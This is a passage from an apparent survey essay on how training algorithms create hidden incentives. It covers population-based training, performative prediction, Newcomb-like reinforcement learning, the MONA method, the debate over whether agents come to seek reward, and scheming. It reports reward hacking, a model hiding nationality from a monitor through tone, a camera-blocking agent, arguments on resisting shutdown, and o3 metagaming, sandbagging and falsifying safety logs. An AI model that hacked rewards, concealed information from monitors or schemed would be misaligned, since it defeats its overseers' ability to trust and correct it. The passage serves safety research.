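The researchers built a similar test for supervised learning. A model predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step and can be predicted perfectly. The inaccurate prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn this strategy, so they passed the test.

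### How the same reward can produce cooperation

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The reward was unchanged, and each learner's own updates still left out future rewards, but large populations often failed both tests, especially when the intervals were short.

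One cause is that the selection step can work on a longer time scale than the learners' own updates. By the end of an interval, an agent that cooperated earlier is already benefiting. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with an outer round of REINFORCE that maximized total reward over the interval. Agents learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step.

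Population-based training sometimes produced cooperation even with intervals of one step, so there must be another cause. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, and its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selection can therefore favour cooperators without taking future rewards into account.

In an example with five agents, all cooperate at first and earn 0. Agent 1 then switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the algorithm copies it over agent 2. At the next step, agent 2 earns 1/2 because its previous action was cooperation, while agent 1 earns −1/2. The algorithm then copies agent 2 over agent 1, which replaces one defector with another. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so cooperators start to replace the defectors.

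The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it in the past. Suppose a share c of the agent's cooperative actions came straight after cooperation, and a share d of its defections came straight after defection. With no weight on future rewards, the average rewards are

Q(cooperate) = c − 1 and Q(defect) = 1/2 − d

If c and d are both 0.5, cooperation has a value of −0.5 and defection has a value of 0, so defection looks better. If the agent usually repeats its previous action, so that c and d are both 0.9, the values are −0.1 and −0.4, and cooperation looks better.

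In three of the five Q-learning runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In runs like these, both estimated values stayed near −0.07, which gives c = 0.93 and d = 0.57 by the formulas above. Since switches in the two directions must balance in the long run, an agent with these shares would cooperate about 86% of the time, within the observed range.

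Q-learning failed the test in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that initialization, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that correlation can reveal a hidden incentive, but not that it often does.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next, so cooperating no longer benefits the learner that did it.

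Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level in both tests. It also prevented Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with one-step intervals, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed the readership faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that.

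Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes. The copies of the service started with the same readers but diverged, so the best recommendations for one copy could be wrong for another. Without population-based training, the swaps mainly made learning harder. The simulation is a very simple model of a real service, and the researchers built the feedback effects into it, so it can show that a training method strengthens such effects but not how strong they are in practice.

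### Stable and optimal predictions

We can often calculate where training will end when the update leaves out a model's effect on its data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank may charge an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

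Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be its loss on an example Z. The performative risk is the expected loss on the data that the model itself produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal point minimizes this risk:

θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable point is the best model for the data it produces, with those data held fixed:

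θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_PS)

Retraining a stable model on the data it induces returns the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes such a model as one whose optimality nobody can refute with that data. Another model may still do better on the different data it would itself induce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θX. Suppose the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so it depends partly on the prediction. The loss is the squared error.

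If we start from θ = 0 and repeatedly retrain the model on the data it produces, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is 1/3. The table compares the two values when X = 1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

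The stable model's predictions are accurate. The optimal model's predictions exaggerate the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. The gain from a more predictable coin outweighs the penalty for exaggerating.

The derivative of the risk shows what retraining leaves out:

dPR/dθ = 2(θ − 0.2 − 0.2θ) − 0.4θ

The first part of the gradient is the effect on the risk of changing the model while the data stay the same. The second is the effect on the risk of the change in the data that the model causes. At θ = 0.25 the first part is zero, so retraining stops there. The second part is −0.1, so a slightly larger θ would still reduce the risk.

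Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, compare the missing part to a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes software treat a quantity as constant when it computes a gradient. Even if no programmer adds this instruction, training that scores each prediction against an outcome that has already happened has the same effect, because the gradient treats the outcome as fixed even if the prediction influenced it. A learner that instead tries many predictions and records each one's score accounts for their influence and can find the optimal prediction.

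Treutlein and Hudson prefer the stable point for an AI system that answers questions about the future, because its predictions match its beliefs and it doesn't choose them for their effects on the world. But they warn that there may be several stable points with very different consequences. They also point out that a search over training settings could bypass the stop-gradient by selecting for total score, much as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

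The stable point can be a good approximation to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too sharply with the data, and if the model affects the data only weakly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that people who deploy a model usually want the optimal point but often aim for the stable one because it is easier to find.

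If the data respond more strongly, the stable point can be the worst possible choice. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example that we can write as

ℓ(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2, with z = 0.75θ

For a fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ². Starting from θ = 8, retraining gives 6, 4.5 and then 3.375, while the risk rises from −16 to −9, −5.1 and −2.8. Training converges to θ = 0, where the risk is at its maximum, because each round picks the best model for the current data and ignores that the new model will change the data in a way that raises the risk.

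If z = εθ in this example, retraining converges to zero for ε below 1, but zero is the worst point for any ε above 0.5, so convergence isn't evidence of a good score. Miller and colleagues suggest first estimating how the model changes the data, then minimizing the risk with that change included. They prove that this can find the optimum efficiently when the model shifts the data linearly.

### Environments that respond to the policy

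An agent can measure an action's influence by trying it, unless other people respond to the agent's general policy, which one unusual action leaves almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars as an example. If a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may get better results. But if every car of this type always drives carefully, other drivers may learn to cut in front of it, which would make careful driving slower and less safe than the daily comparison suggested.

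The simplest case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one box or two, and a predictor who knows its policy has already decided what to put in the first box. In a version with small payoffs, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the expected rewards are

R(one box) = 10p and R(two boxes) = 5 + 10p

Taking two boxes earns 5 more than taking one at every value of p. But the policy's expected reward is 10p² + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking two earns 5. Dividing these payoffs by 10 and subtracting 1 gives the average payoffs in the game against one's past self, where the previous action takes the predictor's place.

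Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, which is one where every action the policy takes has the highest expected value given that the agent follows that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy converges, and that it eventually picks an action with the highest estimate almost always.

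The learner can only settle on a self-consistent policy, meaning one under which no other action is better. Otherwise, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and it would switch. In Newcomb's problem, always taking two boxes is the only self-consistent policy, so the learner can't converge to the best policy. The test for self-consistency changes an action while holding the policy fixed, much like the single-step deviations that explain the local optima in the two-state problem.

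Self-consistent policies aren't always worse. The table compares three of the problems Bell and colleagues discuss. In the coordination game, the agent plays against a copy of its own policy and earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids the one a predictor expects it to choose.

| Problem | Self-consistent policies and expected rewards | Best policy |
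|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always take two boxes (5) | Always take one box (10) |
| Coordination game | Always A (2), always B (1), or A with probability 1/3 (2/3) | Always A (2) |
| Death in Damascus | Choose each city half the time (5) | The same (5) |

In Death in Damascus, the best policy is to choose each city with probability one half. This policy is self-consistent, but some learners can't settle on it. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random choices, so it can't give the two cities equal probability, and its policy never converges. A softmax learner chooses actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with its estimates. In simulations of a similar problem with unequal payoffs, a softmax learner reliably converged to the best policy if it reduced the randomness of its choices slowly enough.

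Softmax learners can also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which the only self-consistent policy is to choose each action equally often, and prove that the learner almost surely never settles on a policy. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing was ten times the reward for winning, ε-greedy learners cycled between the actions, and the cycles grew longer over time.

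These results depend on the learner continuing to explore. If it stops trying an action, its estimate for that action may remain wrong. A learner that has always taken one box and never tries two can therefore keep taking one, which is the best policy, even though accurate estimates would lead it to take two.

Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods as an open question, but we can work out the exact update for Newcomb's problem. REINFORCE doesn't differentiate the reward's dependence on the policy. Its slope with respect to p, the probability of taking one box, is 10p − (5 + 10p) = −5, while the true slope is +5. So REINFORCE also moves towards taking two boxes.

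To find the best policy, a learner has to compare whole policies. It could follow one policy long enough for the environment to respond, record the average reward, and then try another. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a related approach for small Newcomb-like problems. Its agent evaluates policies more directly and plans for the worst case when uncertain about its environment.

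### Limiting the horizon on purpose

An engineer can also deliberately leave part of the objective out of the training update. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. In a multi-step reward hack, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would be enough alone. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that doesn't reinforce the early action for the reward it makes possible later.

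The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA doesn't count later rewards. It trains action a in situation s to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later, without seeing what actually happens. The agent can therefore learn to carry out long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

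In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not on how much of the problem they covered. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code that follows earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward when training that step, which is 0.9 either way, so it favours neither.

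With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. Each result held over ten runs. Both models tried the reward hack during training, so they differed in what training reinforced. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, because it was otherwise too good at the task to have much to learn.

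In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only its rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. This change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

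The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. The researchers once reversed the sign of the monitor's score by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it explored subtler ways of conveying it. If so, its initial habits affected which reward hack it learned.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2. Blocking the camera takes extra steps, but the episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalty can't exceed 0.5.

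Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but over a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

The protection disappears if approval depends on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality, even though the agent was trained to optimize only one step ahead. If the overseer plays out the whole episode and approves whatever earns the most, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

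MONA also can't prevent a reward hack that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the expected test inputs and returns stored answers. The agent may also try to manipulate the overseer into approving its current action. Engineers therefore need to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

The main drawback is that the agent may not learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but presented it as an option for more capable systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

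MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but a model may still hack its reward because of tendencies it acquired elsewhere. The experiments with population-based training also suggest that if engineers train many agents with MONA and keep the ones with the highest total reward over whole episodes, they could select for multi-step reward hacks that the updates don't reinforce.

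In practice, the overseer's approval may also have to come from a trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this on the grid task. In the original data for a neural network agent, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never hacked and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers that estimated whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained this way didn't hack either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

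Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most set-ups only once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task properly, or to block the camera after all.

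## The dispute over whether trained agents will seek reward

Many people expect that a capable agent trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward itself, and will take control of the reward signal if it gets the chance. They argue that a reward-seeker, a model that chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward, scores best in training, so training will produce one. This may be the most debated objective-level argument in AI safety.

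### Turner's case

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this inference misunderstands what reward does. The argument is mainly about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE. For a single action, the REINFORCE update is

θ_new = θ_old + η·R·∇log π(a | s)

The reward R appears in the update only as a multiplier. The other terms depend on the action and on how the network currently computes it. The policy doesn't need to represent R, and often doesn't receive it as an input.

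Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash, bins and arm movements at the time, so the updates strengthen those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner questions whether it would then seize the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened computations aimed at button presses. The robot would also expect pressing the button to turn it into an agent that presses buttons instead of clearing trash. If it cares about clearing trash, that is a reason to leave the button alone.

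Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward with the task unfinished to finishing the task without reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition. Turner also expected capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but as a secondary aim.

Turner gives two reasons why selection for high reward doesn't settle whether trained agents will seek reward. First, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet few people make fitness their goal. Second, selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the environment, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

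### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies. But he replied that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is strong prima facie evidence that gradient descent will learn A. He argued that the mere possibility of a non-convex loss doesn't remove this evidence, and that a critic has to identify the specific failure that would stop training from reaching A and explain why we should expect it.

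Christiano thought reward-seeking would have the lower loss once a model understood the world well. A policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, because real reward signals are imperfect and the action that earns the most reward sometimes doesn't complete the task.

He also thought Turner's argument might rule out things that models do learn. If a model can't start to think about reward because it isn't already doing so, then GPT-3, which began with no grasp of meaning, should never have learned to use the meanings of words. Turner answered that supervised learning, unlike reinforcement learning, supplies an exact gradient towards the right output. He added that training builds the features an agent needs for its decisions. An agent rewarded for leaving mazes has to tell exits from walls, but it can do that without representing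 the place in a computer's memory where its reward is stored.

Christiano pointed out that many people do want descendants who thrive, and that further evolutionary selection would probably strengthen this desire. The comparison between evolution and AI training is also imperfect because humans had no concept of genetic fitness for nearly all of their history, so evolution could not have made it their goal. A language model differs because it is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

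### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner did describe a specific failure. In this example, an agent has always earned a reward of 1 for reaching a raspberry. In a new task, a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. The agent understands its training well enough to predict that if it eats the blueberry, the update will make it pursue blueberries in future and get fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze.

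This is another case of rarely sampled behaviour. If the agent enters the maze with a small probability p, the time it takes to learn to seek the blueberry is still proportional to 1/p, although the blueberry's extra reward of 99 makes that time 99 times shorter. If the agent never enters, it gets no update towards blueberries.

One critic objected that this agent has an odd combination of abilities. If it can predict how a reward would change its parameters, it can also predict the reward, and a sensible planning agent would go and get it. The critic expected EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, to take the blueberry.

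Whether the agent goes into the maze depends on how it scores its plans. If it adds up predicted reward, the blueberry plan scores 100 and the raspberry plan scores 1, so it goes in. If it uses values it learned from raspberries, the blueberry plan may score close to zero even though the agent correctly predicts a reward of 100. Another participant defended Turner by noting that practical planners rely on learned values, which can differ from the true reward. The critic replied that EfficientZero keeps correcting its values with the rewards its model predicts, so a predicted reward of 100 would soon raise the blueberry's value.

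The example therefore works only for an agent that can foresee how training would change it and whose choices aren't tied to predicted reward. A person who avoids an addictive drug comes close to this. Whether training produces such an agent is an empirical question, and the essay on behavioural selection doesn't address it. Its follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says the model's most important omission is the effect of an AI's reflection and deliberation on its motives.

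### Three claims that get mixed together

Some of the disagreement arises because the same discussion contains three claims with different consequences.

**Training is suboptimal.** Gradient descent can fail to reach the best policy for any of the reasons in the earlier sections. This alone isn't evidence against reward-seeking in particular, since a poor optimizer might equally fail to produce an agent that does the task as intended. Christiano's demand for a specific failure applies here.

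**Several motives earn the same reward.** Suppose 1% of a coding agent's tasks have a faulty test that fails correct programs. An agent that always writes the correct program earns 0.99 on average, while a reward-seeker that works out what each test will accept earns 1.00. So does an agent that likes writing correct programs but has learned to recognize and satisfy that kind of faulty test. The objective favours the last two agents over the first, which supports Christiano, but it doesn't favour the reward-seeker over the other, which supports Turner. This tie doesn't come from optimization error, so a better optimizer would not break it.

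There are more candidates than this example suggests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously some similar motives that are at least comparably plausible. For instance, a model might aim to preserve its current behaviour through training, and so forgo reward in a test that its developers would use to identify and remove that behaviour.

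In the blueberry example, the agent's choices determine what data it learns from, and so which updates it receives. It might therefore never learn the best policy, even if that policy would be easy to learn from the right data. Researchers can check for this by forcing the agent to try the action it neglects. Turner accepted that an agent forced to take control of its own reward signal would learn to keep doing so.

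### Policies that learn to pursue reward

Turner's argument is about what the training algorithm does to a policy. But the policy may itself contain a learning algorithm, which can pursue reward even if the training algorithm only strengthens past behaviour.

A machine has two levers. The better one pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and occasionally they swap payout rates. A network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE while the left lever is better, learns to pull left. If the rates swap after training ends, the network keeps pulling left forever, because it learned a habit of pulling left and not to seek reward.

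A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap if it is trained with its past actions and rewards as inputs. Each failure is three times as likely if the levers have swapped (75% against 25%), so it triples the odds of a swap. If those odds start at 1 to 100, they are 81 to 100 after four failures and 243 to 100 after five. The best policy changes levers at that point, and a well-trained network will do roughly the same with its parameters frozen, because it has learned to use reward to decide what to do.

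A simple training algorithm can therefore produce a policy that tracks reward if the architecture can carry the information and the training tasks require it. So we can't infer from the form of the REINFORCE update that the trained policy will ignore reward, although this doesn't show that the recurrent network would interfere with the machine to get reward. Conversely, an agent that plans for reward can turn a plan it uses often into a habit that requires less computation.

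### Does the path of training matter for scheming?

The dispute matters most for a model that seeks reward as a means to something else. In this literature, a schemer is a model that performs well in training because it wants to gain power later for aims its developers didn't intend. It earns as much reward as a model that values reward for its own sake, so the training objective doesn't favor either one. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith asks whether the order in which training builds a model's motives could determine which kind of model it produces.

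If gradient descent consistently favours one kind of model and has enough time, it could gradually replace whatever kind came first. Schemers may benefit from having simpler goals, but they need extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves their plans and to check whether to stop behaving well. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning probably hurts them more than simplicity helps, though both effects may be small. The effects may matter more early in training, when a weaker model has less capacity to spare.

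Carlsmith describes two ways the path could lead to scheming, if it does matter. In one, the model happens to acquire an ambitious long-term goal that goes along with good performance. It then gains situational awareness, which means it understands that it is a model in training and how training could change it. From then on it performs well to protect its goal. Developers could try to train such goals away before the model becomes aware, but they may not think of every goal to test for. A language model may also be close to situational awareness by the time it finishes learning from text.

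In the other, the newly aware model has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward, and training changes it into whatever nearby model earns the maximum. Suppose its goal is to get gold coins in the current episode, but curiosity sometimes distracts it. Training could remove the curiosity, or it could remove the time limit, leaving a model whose goal is to get gold over all time and that cooperates now in order to get more later.

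Gradient descent can find that second change only if part of it already improves performance. If a model that cares slightly about later episodes does no better in the current one, the gradient won't push it to care more. Similarly, a network learning to multiply numbers gains little from getting a few more digit products right. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection, but can't rule out that a model with very many parameters could make the change through small steps that each improve performance.

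If such routes exist, the number of possible schemers matters, because almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal can motivate scheming. Carlsmith compares this to a town with ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones. If their locations are random and independent, the restaurant nearest to any given house is Chinese with probability 100/110, or about 91%. But the locations of scheming goals may not be independent, because every change from a short-term goal to a scheming one has to extend the model's time horizon. If that step is hard, all the scheming goals are hard to reach.

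Early training also tends to leave the model near goals that its developers intended, since pursuing those goals has earned it reward. The advantage could be greater if the model has no single goal that training can edit, because turning a collection of short-term habits into a long-term plan would mean changing many of them and building new reasoning to connect them. Carlsmith ends up fairly worried by both stories, though he isn't confident in either.

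### The power-seeking theorems

A similar gap between optimal and trained behaviour appears in theorems about power. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, optimal policies for most reward functions keep the agent's options open. They measured a state's power by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down (outcome A), or right, into a room where it can choose outcome B or C. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. In four of them, the best outcome is B or C, so an optimal agent goes right. Here "most reward functions" means most ways of rearranging the same values among the outcomes. In general, the theorems require one choice to lead to a set of options that contains a copy of the options available through the other.

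The theorems assume a reward function and a policy that is optimal for it. They don't cover learning, so applying them to a trained agent requires an objective-level argument. Their count of reward functions also doesn't establish which ones developers will choose, and a developer can always pick one of the two orders in which shutdown is best.

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging the values redirects its choices in a corresponding way. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, and it also goes right in four of the six cases. An agent that goes left whatever the values are isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

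For a trained agent, the procedure is all of training, and the assumption is that a different reward would have led to a correspondingly different policy. On-policy exploration can break this assumption. If the untrained agent almost never goes right, it doesn't learn what B and C are worth, and a realistic amount of training may produce a policy that ends at shutdown for all six orders.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took another approach in 2023. They assumed that training gives the agent a goal consistent with the rewards it received, with no bias towards goals that favour shutdown, and that the agent pursues this goal optimally in a new situation. They proved that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown. The result does not require the agent to seek reward, but it still assumes that training produces an agent with a goal and the ability to pursue it well.

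### A toy model of reward-seeking

Turner's original argument relied on the idea that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward that could be reinforced. In 2025 he acknowledged that a language model could learn such thoughts from text. The question is then whether reinforcement learning will amplify them.

*Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, offers a simple mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how to get reward, with probability p, or doesn't. Its expected reward is s in the first case and l in the second, so overall it is

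J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

The essay calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because the habits behind l may be useful in only one environment. Training can change all three quantities. Each lies between 0 and 1, so we can write it in terms of its log-odds, as we did for the agent choosing between two behaviours. If training follows the gradient of J, the log-odds change at these rates:

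- for p: p(1 − p)·(s − l)
- for s: α_s·p·s(1 − s)
- for l: α_l·(1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The constants α_s and α_l, called learnabilities, let one skill be easier to learn than the other. The first rate is positive as long as reasoning about reward earns more than not reasoning about it. Under the other two, each skill improves only in proportion to how often the agent uses it.

Suppose the agent rarely reasons about reward at the start (p = 0.01) but does so effectively, with a reward-seeking skill of s = 0.8 against a local skill of l = 0.2, and both learnabilities are 1. The log-odds of p initially rise at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.006, and those of l at 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.158, about 27 times as fast. When the local skill catches up with the reward-seeking skill, p has risen only from 1% to 1.04%. It then declines, because the agent has hardly practised the reward-seeking skill and the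 local skill overtakes it.

Suppose the agent is now trained on 50 such environments at once. They all share the tendency to reason about reward, but each skill has to be learned separately in each environment. Training in every environment then raises p, so its log-odds rise at 0.297, almost twice as fast as those of each local skill.

| | 1 environment | 50 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate for p | 0.006 | 0.297 |
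| Initial rate for each l | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Highest p | 1.04% | close to 100% |
| Local skill after long training | close to 1 | below 0.4 |
| Total reward after long training | close to the maximum | close to the maximum |

With 50 environments, the agent reasons about reward half the time by the time its local skills reach about 0.34. Those skills then stop improving because the agent rarely uses them. Both agents end up with nearly the maximum reward, so we couldn't use the best achievable score to predict how they would differ.

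We can also estimate how many environments it takes. While p is small, 1/p falls at a rate of about N(s − l), where N is the number of environments. The gap s − l starts at 0.6 and shrinks to zero as the local skill catches up, adding up to about 3.9 over that period. To bring 1/p down from 100, we therefore need N to be about 100/3.9, or 26. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, we need about 256. The boundary is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which matches the essay's result.

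Having varied environments matters here only because reward-seeking transfers between them better than local skills. If local skills transferred just as well, training on 50 environments would speed up both equally, and p would again peak at 1.04%. Reward-seeking can also win from a worse start if the skill itself is quick to learn or transfers well.

The essay then drops the assumption that all environments are alike. It simulates up to 10,000 environments with different skills and learnabilities, and lets transfer depend on how similar two environments are. Reward-seeking still increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

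The argument depends heavily on these provisos. The model also assumes that every attempt is one of two types, that reward-seeking is a single quantity, that transfer between environments adds up linearly, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the agent does think about reward. The essay calls the last assumption unrealistic and suggests that dropping it would make reward-seeking more likely. The model also omits any disadvantage from the extra reasoning, and including one would make reward-seeking less likely. One reader of the essay noted that transfer alone doesn't identify reward-seeking, since arithmetic is also useful in many environments.

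Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions directly. The essay proposes testing them on small language models whose starting tendency and skills the researchers can set. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reaches a compatible conclusion from a second toy model, in which the strategies an agent happens to explore first can determine the solution it learns.

### Evidence from language models

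A 2025 joint study of anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. In March 2026, OpenAI traced these thoughts to a phase of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. During that phase, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it wasn't training on alignment tests.

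A broader category, which OpenAI calls metagaming, also increased, in capability tests as well as alignment tests. It covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's scenario, such as wondering whether hidden tests will run later. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while their length stayed about the same. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and thoughts about evaluation became much more common over training. This didn't happen when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment.

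Later training had mixed effects. The table compares the model at the end of the capabilities stretch with the released version of o3.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a penalty | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In a third test, with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the large drop in the first row meant that the model had come to behave well for the intended reasons or that it had stopped writing down its other reasons.

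A model can think about a grader without obeying it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which o3 checkpoints were asked for one kind of number while a stray hint indicated that a different kind would earn reward. The later checkpoint followed the hint more often than the earlier one, even when the hint was written in an extremely obscure programming language that it had to decode in its reasoning. Telling it that following the hint would be misaligned, or warning it that people would review its reasoning, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. It sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

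A model may suspect that such a hint is itself a test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what o3 checkpoints believed about the grader through further training rather than through the prompt. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it.

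Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by using a tool they had promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

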